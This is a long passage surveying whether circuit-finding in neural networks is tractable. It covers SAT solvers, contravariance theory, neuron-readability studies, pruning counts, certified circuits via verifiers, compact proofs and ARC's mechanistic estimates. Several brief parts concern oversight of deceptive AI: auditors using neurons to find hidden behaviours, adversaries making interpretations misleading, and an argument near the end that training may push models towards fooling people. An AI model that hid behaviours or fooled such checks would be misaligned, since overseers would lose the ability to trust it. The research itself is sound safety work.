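Most of these solvers guess the value of one variable and work out what follows. If one condition is "a or b" and a is false, then b must be true. When the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver finds which guesses caused it and adds a condition that excludes that combination. For example, if the 3rd and 40th of 50 guesses are enough to cause the contradiction, the new condition excludes that pair of values whatever the other 48 are, which eliminates a quarter of all possible assignments.

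Some small formulas defeat this method. One encodes the question of whether 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes without sharing. They can't, and the formula has only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that proofs for this type of formula grow exponentially with the number of holes if they use the solvers' style of reasoning. Random formulas can be just as hard. A random 3-SAT formula with a thousand variables and about 4.27 conditions per variable can be too hard for a solver that can handle a million variables from a chip design. "Typical" instances are therefore not always easy, and their difficulty depends on where they come from.

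Industrial formulas must have some structure that random ones lack. One candidate is a small "backdoor", a set of variables that makes the rest of the formula easy once we fix their values. If we knew a backdoor of 20 variables in a formula with a million variables, we would have to try only about a million settings of those 20. Another candidate is clustering, where most conditions link variables within the same cluster. Both help explain the solvers' success, but neither explains it fully, because finding a small backdoor can itself be hard and researchers have built clustered formulas that remain difficult. No theory reliably predicts from a formula how long a solver will need.

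So a problem can be NP-complete and still be manageable in practice, but we have to check this separately for each source of instances. Adolfi and colleagues suggest applying well-understood methods for NP-complete problems to interpretability queries. For the local circuit query, we could write a formula with one variable per neuron, marking whether the neuron is in the circuit, and further conditions describing the network's arithmetic. The formula would have to account for every connection, so for a model with billions of weights it would be far larger than the formulas solvers usually handle.

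A solver that finishes could also show that no circuit of the requested size exists, and many solvers can produce a proof of this for another program to check. Current heuristic methods for finding circuits return a circuit that we can test for faithfulness, but they give no evidence that a smaller one doesn't exist.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

A theory from neuroscience offers a reason to expect order in trained networks. In 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins described a "contravariance principle", which holds that for a network of a given size, the harder the task, the fewer ways there are to do it, so any two networks that succeed are more likely to be similar. There are many ways to tell bright pictures from dark ones, but presumably far fewer to recognise a thousand kinds of object. Cao and Yamins meant the principle to explain why networks trained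 on such tasks develop activity similar to the brain's.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this view in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly aligned if multiplying one layer's activations by fixed weights and adding constants gives the other layer's activations. The information in one network's "dog" neuron can then still be spread over fifty neurons in the other. Two layers are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from scale.

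Their first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the first. For the most common type of neuron, a graph of the output has a kink where it starts to rise from zero. Multiplying by weights and adding constants cannot remove a kink. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the neurons act, their kinks must be in the same places. The argument covers only neurons whose kink affects the next layer on the inputs in question.

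The theorem measures a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of such neurons that a layer needs for the network to solve the task. In a layer of d neurons, at least a fraction m/d must match neurons in the other network. If the layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs 900, at least 90% of the layer's neurons must match.

Under the second theorem, if two networks have no redundant neurons and their final layers are weakly aligned, then their earlier layers are strongly aligned, except for a set of weights that a random choice would have zero probability of landing in. In transformers, the matching applies to perceptron neurons and attention heads, but not to individual channels in the pathway that carries information from layer to layer.

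If this holds for large models, a mechanism found in one model is likely to exist in others trained on the same task, so a search could start from it instead of from all 2^n groups of neurons. But a problem with few solutions can still be hard, as a Sudoku with exactly one solution can be. In the 1980s, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that satisfiability stays hard even if we know there is at most one solution, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

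The assumption about redundancy is also a serious limitation. If a task needed every neuron in a network, finding a circuit for the whole task would be trivial, because the circuit would be the whole network. Trained networks seem to be far from this. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested several types of network and found that they could often remove many weights without harming performance, and that the proportion they could remove was about the same for small and large networks. Circuit search is difficult partly because there are so many ways to leave things out, and the second theorem does not cover networks with this much redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi say that future work has to test whether real networks are close enough to minimal.

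### Goodfire's case for readable neurons

The most optimistic recent evidence comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the company's mission as advancing the science of interpretability and moving past "the era of black boxes". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire in 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata. Goodfire therefore benefits if people believe that networks are readable, but much of its evidence concerns models with public weights, so others can check it.

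*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, offers a "working hypothesis" about why neurons once looked hopeless to interpret. Researchers had found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that were right, researchers would first have to separate the concepts, usually by training a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

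Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced this idea, in which information about cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misinterpreted it. They had assumed that later neurons extracted the car information from the dog neurons, but he has found none that do. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1, the image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. He added ordinary architectural improvements that others had introduced to help deep networks learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret in the retrained model. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds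 of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine vision models in experiments with people and found no benefit from scale by itself (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023). This earlier result does not conflict with Cammarata's, because Cammarata attributes the improvement to architecture.

For language models, his figures are preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures are hard to compare because the models, tools and definitions differed.

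Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated jobs, though anyone who had watched it develop would see one job that had grown.

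### Switching off 92% of the activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives more exact measurements for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its perceptron layers into many modules called experts. A router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few experts.

For each token, the team set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the probability the model typically assigns to the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

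The team then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A second model used the descriptions in three tests:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- It estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that could be undone.
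- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most demanding because the description has to support the model's actual computation. The first is fairly easy because random text is usually about a different subject, and distinguishing "Colorado" from a recipe takes much less understanding than distinguishing it from "Utah". Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

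The pruning experiment matters for complexity because it doesn't search through combinations of neurons. It only sorts activations, which takes very little time, and the neurons it selected worked nearly as well as the whole model. But the set changes with every token, so the neurons needed for a long text may include most of the model. The loss is also an average, so it tolerates errors that the exact circuit query does not.

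### A smaller share but a larger number

A fixed-parameter algorithm is useful only if its parameter stays small as models grow. One possible parameter is the number of neurons a model must keep per token to stay within a permitted rise in loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured this number in 23 open-weight models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, with the permitted rise set at Goodfire's 2.9%.

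In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still about twenty times higher.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
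| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For exhaustive search, the number of remaining neurons matters more than their share of the network. Trying every subset of 286,000 neurons would be as hopeless as trying every subset of the full network. However, these figures show only how many neurons are enough when we choose them by strength. A better selection method might need far fewer, and the smallest sufficient set might grow slowly or not at all. The neurons also have to support the whole next-token prediction, which is more than most circuits are meant to explain.

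The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Goodfire didn't touch the shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%.

### Training networks to have simpler circuits

OpenAI took a more direct approach with the weight-sparse transformers introduced in the previous section. Its researchers forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. When they pruned the model for a task, they replaced the activations of the discarded parts with their averages. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss on ordinary text.

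Weight-sparse models need far more computing power to match the ability of ordinary models, and OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The results show that we can train some networks to have small circuits for simple tasks, but not that ordinary networks already have them.

Sparse connections do not remove the worst case either. In the friendship network, each friendship neuron takes input from two people, so with 2,000 people, only one in a thousand of the possible connections between the two layers exists. Finding the clique is still just as hard. If weight-sparse models are easier to search, training must have given them some further structure.

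Mixture-of-experts models offer a kind of sparsity that takes less compute, because each token uses only a few experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares twelve models and finds that individual units in mixture-of-experts designs tend to respond to one concept at a time. The effect is stronger when the model uses fewer experts at once. Part of it may come from how tokens are sorted, since an expert that receives mostly tokens about cooking will seem to specialise in cooking partly because it rarely receives any others. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective.

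### What the current evidence leaves out

Adolfi and colleagues take the failures of existing methods as a sign that real networks are no easier than the worst case. They write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis "captures a lower bound on real-world complexity". This cannot be literally true for a fixed query, because no network of a given size can take longer than the hardest one. The claim makes more sense if it means that experimenters want more than the formal query requires, such as a circuit that works on varied data and that people can understand. The failures are weak evidence about the query itself, because nobody knew the best possible circuits in those networks.

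Another objection is that results depend on the text researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks which prompts and documents it relied on. The post proposes tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. These tests matter because people want interpretability to warn them about behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron with a clear function in ordinary web text may do something else in an attack designed to confuse the model.

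An experiment on addition shows how much circuits can vary even within a narrow task. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) split two-number addition into 64 types by the number of digits in each number. For each type, he ranked more than 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2b by importance, then compared the rankings across types. At a moderate standard of similarity, the 64 circuits fell into about five families. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from problems with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the sum. The model's accuracy could also differ by more than 20% between the two orders.

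Under a looser standard, all 64 circuits belonged to one family, which suggests that they share some important parts. So the model has structure that a search could exploit, but less than it would have if it used a single general method for addition.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Findings about readability therefore also need a comparison with untrained networks.

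### Readable neurons and small circuits

Even if every neuron in a model had one clear function, the smallest faithful circuit could still be hard to find, as it is in the friendship network. Ranking the parts by how often removing each one changes the answer is a common shortcut that can fail. In the XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, from an earlier section, the smallest faithful circuit is v1 alone, but removing any one of v1 to v5 changes the answer on two of the four inputs. The ranking therefore gives us no reason to choose v1, although we know exactly what each part computes.

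An easy search also does not make neurons easier to interpret. Suppose a model has a layer of ten neurons, and each responds to its own mix of unrelated things, such as cat faces, cars and recipes. A computer can test all 1,024 groups of these neurons almost instantly and find the smallest one that preserves the model's answer, but the neurons in that group would be as hard to interpret as before.

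Experiments on language models have found readable neurons without small circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John credited with a Gospel. The neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, so it has a single role even though it looks polysemantic from what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

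Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so a person could interpret them individually, but no small group was responsible. The ablation query is to find the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the model's answer, and that set may therefore be large even when every neuron has a sensible label.

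Readable neurons can be useful even if nobody finds the smallest circuit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These uses require finding some informative neurons, a task similar to the concept-neuron query, which has a fast algorithm.

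The strongest evidence about circuit size comes from Arora and colleagues, who found the circuit of about 100 neurons for subject–verb agreement described earlier. They used gradients, which estimate each neuron's effect without testing every group of neurons. This fast method found a small circuit in a real language model, though perhaps not the smallest. Arora and colleagues also report that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

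### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test would compare heuristics with exact solvers on trained networks small enough for the solvers to finish. Researchers could train perceptrons with 50, 100, 200 and 400 neurons on the same task and use a solver to find the provably smallest locally faithful circuit for each of several inputs. They could then run the usual heuristics on the same inputs and count the extra neurons in the resulting circuits. Sun, for instance, built circuits from the 200 highest-ranked components and writes that this simple method works well in practice as an approximation, and the comparison would show how close such circuits come to the minimum.

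The solver's running time would be just as informative. Researchers could repeat the experiment after shuffling each network's weights, which keeps their values but destroys the arrangement learned in training. If running time rose slowly with size for trained networks but steeply for shuffled ones, training would be creating structure that algorithms can use. If it rose steeply for both, the optimistic view would be much less plausible, at least for exact answers. Small perceptrons might still be a poor guide to language models, so how running time grows with network size would matter more than any single result.

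For models too large for exact solvers, the best evidence for this view would be a parameter that stays small as models grow and a fixed-parameter algorithm that exploits it. Adolfi and colleagues have shown that keeping network depth and the size of the requested circuit small does not make the problem tractable in general. A better candidate might be the number of neurons that remain after a fast test proves the others irrelevant to the query. If 30 remained, a computer could check all of their roughly one billion subsets. The neuron counts from inneratom-ai are thousands of times higher, but they come from ranking activations by strength, and nobody has yet measured how many neurons a proof-based test would leave.

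## The view that guarantees are worth their computing cost

Unless P = NP, no method can answer the hard queries quickly and correctly on every network. Heuristic methods are fast but can give wrong answers. Some researchers instead use programs that may run for hours, or stop without an answer, but whose answers come with a proof.

One reason to compute a proof is that someone may deliberately search for cases that tests miss. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that interpretable replacement networks, which researchers study in place of a model that is harder to read, are fragile. An adversary could exploit this fragility to make an interpretation misleading. The paper argues that the same insight lets people certify when they can trust an interpretation.

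### How a program proves something about a network

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. It tries either to prove that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output or to find one that does. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier can't run the network on each one.

The three-neuron network from the first section shows how this can work. Suppose its two switches are dimmers that can take any value from 0 to 1. With both at 1, the total A + B − 2C is 0, so the answer is 0. We can prove that the answer stays at 0 whenever both dimmers are between 0.8 and 1. A and B are at most 1. C adds the two dimmers and subtracts 1, so it is at least 0.6. So the total is at most 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1.

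If the dimmers can go down to 0.72, C can be as low as 0.44 and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.12, but the proof needs a limit below 1. The real maximum is 0.56. The calculation overestimates it because it combines the highest values of A and B with the lowest value of C, although C is low only when A and B are low too. We can fix this by splitting the region in two. The limit is then 0.98 when the first dimmer is below 0.86 and 0.84 when it is above. Both limits are below 1, so the proof is complete.

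Modern verifiers combine bounding and splitting. Hadad and colleagues use one called α,β-CROWN, which also won the 2026 contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It uses limits that vary linearly with the input rather than fixed ones, so it can partly account for how neurons rise and fall together. It can also split a problem according to whether a neuron is active. Each split can double the number of cases, which is how the exponential computing time of an NP-hard problem arises in practice.

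### Certifying a circuit

Standard verifiers analyse one network, but checking faithfulness requires comparing two, the full network and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues solve this with a "siamese" encoding, which joins the full network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input, and treats the pair as one larger network that outputs both results. If the verifier proves that the two results differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every input in the region, the circuit is faithful throughout the region.

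The search is the greedy one from an earlier section, which tries to remove one part at a time, but it checks each removal with a proof instead of the usual test on examples. If the verifier runs out of time, the search keeps the part. Timeouts can therefore make the circuit larger than necessary, but they don't make it unfaithful.

Hadad and colleagues compared this method with a greedy search that tests each circuit only on sample images. For each circuit in the three classification tasks, they took three images of the same class and allowed every pixel value to shift slightly. On the MNIST handwritten digits, for example, each value could shift by up to 0.01, and the circuit's score for the correct digit had to stay within 2 of the full network's score. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits from the sampling method met the same condition.

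| Task | Parts in the network | Average circuit size, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Seconds per circuit, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 / 612 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 / 2,971 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 / 991 |
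| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 / 180 |

All the certified circuits were robust, and on average they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. On MNIST, the proof took about 2,000 times as long as sampling.

The sampling method was a weak baseline, however, because it tested circuits only on the three images themselves. A program that searched for nearby images on which the circuit fails would probably have caught many of the bad circuits with little computation. Results from the verification competition also suggest that finding failures often takes little computation, while proving that none remain takes much more. A deliberately simple tool found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982.

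The circuits also stay small only when the region is small. When Hadad and colleagues let each MNIST pixel shift by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew from 16 to 29 of the network's 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits were robust. A circuit that contains most of the network explains very little, even if it is certain to be faithful.

The results also depend on the criterion a circuit must meet. In another test on MNIST, the circuit had to keep the correct digit ahead of its closest rival by at least half the original margin. Sampled circuits averaged 5 neurons and were robust in 73% of cases, while certified circuits averaged 12 neurons.

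### Certifying the patched values

Hadad and colleagues can certify that the circuit works for a whole range of replacement values for the neurons outside it, instead of setting those neurons to zero or to averages. The circuit runs on a fixed image, and every neuron outside it takes its value from a run of the full network on any image in the region around that one.

On MNIST, 58% of the circuits chosen with zeros and 56% of those chosen with averages passed this test. The certified circuits all passed and were smaller, with 17 neurons on average instead of 19 or 20. On CIFAR-10, certified circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters, and each took an hour and a half to find.

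The circuits on MNIST may be smaller partly because the test is lenient. The replacement values come from a nearly identical image, so the neurons outside the circuit still carry most of the information about it. If the region shrank to the original image alone, every circuit would pass, including an empty one. In an experiment that combined both kinds of certificate, the search once returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results. A stricter test would take replacement values from very different images, but the larger region would be harder to verify.

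### Proving that no smaller circuit exists

A single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit only if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Monotonicity can fail when zeros are used as replacement values, as it did in the XOR network.

Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness becomes monotonic if the circuit has to pass both tests at once and the region for replacement values contains the region for inputs. When we add a neuron to a circuit that has passed, the neuron takes the value that the current input gives it instead of a replacement value. That value was already one of the permitted replacements, so the certificate for the smaller circuit also covers the larger one.

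This argument also requires that any mixture of permitted values be permitted. Suppose two neurons outside the circuit both copy the same pixel. They can both be 0.30 or both be 0.31, but the certificate doesn't cover the case where one is 0.30 and the other is 0.31. Adding just one of them to the circuit can create that combination. Neurons in real networks often depend on the same inputs, so this condition is hard to meet. If it fails, the circuit is still provably faithful, but it may not be subset-minimal.

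Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues call a group of parts a blocking set if removing it from the network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. If a faithful circuit contained no part of some blocking set, it would lie entirely within the rest of the network, and by monotonicity the rest would be faithful too, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set.

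A minimum hitting set is a smallest collection of parts that includes at least one from each blocking set on a list. It can't be larger than the smallest faithful circuit, so if it is faithful itself, it is a smallest faithful circuit.

The friendship network from an earlier section, which is monotonic on input 1, shows how this works. It represents five people (P, Q, R, S and T) and their friendships (PQ, PR, QR, RS and ST), and it outputs 1 if at least three friendship neurons are active.

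| Blocking sets considered | Examples | Size of the minimum hitting set |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | R's neuron | 3 |
| Up to two neurons | P's and Q's neurons; S's neuron and the PQ neuron | 6 |
| Up to three neurons | Any three friendship neurons | 8 |

The input neuron, the output neuron and R's neuron are each a blocking set on their own, so the first row gives 3. With blocking sets of up to three neurons, the smallest hitting set has 8 neurons, and the only one of that size is the circuit for the clique of P, Q and R. That circuit is faithful, which proves that no faithful circuit is smaller.

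Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some of the greedy circuits were the same size as the lower limit, so they were as small as possible, provided that faithfulness was monotonic. Some of the hitting sets were also faithful circuits.

The method needs much more computation as the number of neurons grows. A set of 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of up to three, and the experiment needed thousands of verification queries per image. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 167 billion groups of three. Finding a minimum hitting set is also NP-complete, though modern solvers can often find one.

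### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The networks in these experiments are tiny, but verifiers can handle larger ones. One long-standing benchmark in the competition consists of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. When researchers first checked these networks, individual queries took seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries under a limit of about two minutes each. The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

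The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Parameter counts can be a poor guide to difficulty, though. In some of the questions about this network, only a single pixel can change, which leaves far fewer neurons whose state is uncertain than if every pixel could change.

Transformers are harder to verify. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers because their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The 35-billion-parameter language model whose neurons Tigges and colleagues described is about 460,000 times as large. In the competition's text benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes those numbers as input. The proof therefore does not cover the language model.

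For certified circuits, the computation each query requires is a bigger obstacle than the number of queries. The greedy search needs one query per part, and on CIFAR-10 it took about 41 seconds per filter. At that speed, searching the 156 attention heads and perceptron layers of GPT-2 Small would take under two hours. But each query would have to compare two copies of a transformer far larger than any in the competition.

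Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. In the longer term, the competition aims to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a certified circuit is only as reliable as the verifier's code and its handling of rounding errors.

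### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A certificate for a small region doesn't cover the rest of the inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove statements about the whole set of inputs, such as "this model is right on at least 95% of inputs". The obvious way to prove such a statement is to run the model on every input and count the correct answers. Someone who understands how the model works can prove a similar statement with much less computation.

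Gross and colleagues use as their example a small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and no perceptron. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

All the copies use the same method. The attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers hardly matters. On the input 12, 38, 40, 5, 40 gets almost 12 times as much weight as 38 and about 92% of the total, so the model answers 40.

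This explanation lets the proof skip most inputs. Because the head takes a weighted average, the result for 12, 38, 40, 5 can't be worse than the worst result among certain simpler inputs, such as 12, 12, 40, 5 and 38, 38, 40, 5. If the model is right on all of these, it is right on the original input too. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the check fails for any of the simpler inputs, the proof counts the original as a mistake, even if the model answers it correctly.

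With ten numbers instead of four, testing every input would require running the model about 10^18 times, but the shorter proof would take only about six times as much work as before.

Still shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything else. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", because a proof must allow for whatever values of the unexplained parts would do the most damage. They compared 102 proof strategies. Four of them show how much accuracy the shorter proofs lose:

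| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut is well worth taking, since it cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The next one saves much less work and loses 25 points.

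The correction in the third row shows how knowledge about a model can improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose two parts of the model contribute 10 and −9 to the score when a certain number is 20, and 0 and 1 when that number is 30. The total is 1 in both cases. A proof that bounds each part separately has to add the worst values, 0 and −9, so it can guarantee only a total of −9. If we know that the second part depends mostly on this number, we can move its average effect into the first part before looking for the worst case, which raises the guaranteed total to 1.

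### Why noise makes proofs long

After researchers explain a model's main mechanism, small irregularities remain in its weights. Setting them to zero may not change the model's accuracy, but a proof has to show that they can't add up to a large error.

Suppose a shortcut for a calculation introduces 1,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically around 0.3. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the total is 10. We could rule out the worst case by adding up the errors, but that takes as much work as the shortcut was meant to save.

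In the one-layer model that Gross and colleagues studied, the attention weights depend on the product of several matrices. The main pattern in this product, the preference for larger numbers, is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so it approximates the whole product very well. To avoid the time it takes to multiply the matrices, the researchers simplified each one separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

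They suspect that such errors often cancel for no short, understandable reason. If so, a correct explanation of a network's mechanism might not be enough for a short proof. The problem will probably get worse in deeper networks, where errors from one layer pass through all the later ones.

Later work extended the method to other small tasks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have proved useful lower limits for transformers that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and related operations. More detailed explanations again gave better limits. But people wrote these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. It proposes starting from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, instead of a hand-made explanation, but leaves constructing a formal proof to future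 work. Compact proofs therefore still cover only toy models.

### Guarantees that stop short of the largest models

Neither method currently works on the models that cause the most concern. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve. Progress on the collision-avoidance networks gives some support to this expectation, but it has consisted of solving the same 300-neuron problems faster. That is far from handling billions of parameters, especially since computing time can grow exponentially with network size.

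Another reply is to build models that are easier to verify. Bassan and colleagues did this with neural additive models, which need complicated proofs only for small networks with a single input each. Developers can also train ordinary image classifiers to resist small changes in a way that verifiers can confirm, but this lowers their accuracy. One such network in the 2026 competition classifies 85% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but the verifier could confirm its answer for only 60% when each pixel was allowed to shift by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand shifts four times as large, classifies 58% of ordinary photographs correctly.

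Guarantees can be valuable for small networks too, since some small networks help to control aircraft. But a circuit may not be necessary. If a verifier can compare a network with its circuit over a whole region of inputs, it can often check directly whether the network behaves safely there, which is usually easier. The certified circuit adds an explanation that people can rely on, for example when they want to know why the network failed a safety check.

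AI could reduce the human labour that guarantees require. Vibecheck's developers built the verifier in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It came second in the competition, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* used AI tools to write its proofs in Lean, which checked them. Similar tools might remove the need to write compact proofs by hand, but they would not help if noise in a model's weights means that no short proof exists.

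Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would still have to state exactly what to prove. The correct answer is easy to define when the task is finding the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a comparable definition of honesty or harmlessness for a language model, and a proof that the model predicts the next word well would not show whether it is safe.

The noise problem might be easier to avoid. Gross and colleagues suggest considering the typical effect of unexplained errors instead of the worst possible effect. This would give a much better estimate, but not a proof.

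## The view that explanations should be written for algorithms, not people

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a terabyte of weights has an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on keeping very capable AI under human control, also expects networks to be too complex for people to understand fully. It doesn't think people need to. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as large as the network and just as unreadable, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate how the network behaves. (A later section asks whether such an object still counts as an explanation.)

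ARC most wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. To do this, it gives up the proofs described in the previous section. Its estimates should be accurate for typical networks, but are not guaranteed to be accurate for any particular one.

### Reasoning from structure without proof

ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a program outputs 1 if switches 1 and 2 are both on and switches 2 and 3 are both on, and each switch is independently on half the time. Each pair is on a quarter of the time, so if the pairs were unrelated, the program would output 1 a sixteenth of the time. The true figure is an eighth, because both pairs include switch 2. An explanation that includes the shared switch lets us correct the estimate without running the program.

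More recently, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has called such estimates "mechanistic", a word it has not managed to define clearly. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a working rule that a mechanistic estimator should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with 100 on/off inputs outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. An estimate based on these samples would be near 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its estimate only for those hundred inputs out of 2^100, so the estimate stays practically at 0.

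This rule looks perverse, and Winer admits that such estimates can be terrible. He defends it by arguing that training has pushed a model's weights towards whatever looks good to people, and possibly towards fooling them, so good behaviour on the inputs people try may be weak evidence of good behaviour on other inputs. ARC holds that if the network does output 1 on every input, there is a reason for it, and the estimator should get the answer right once its input includes that reason.

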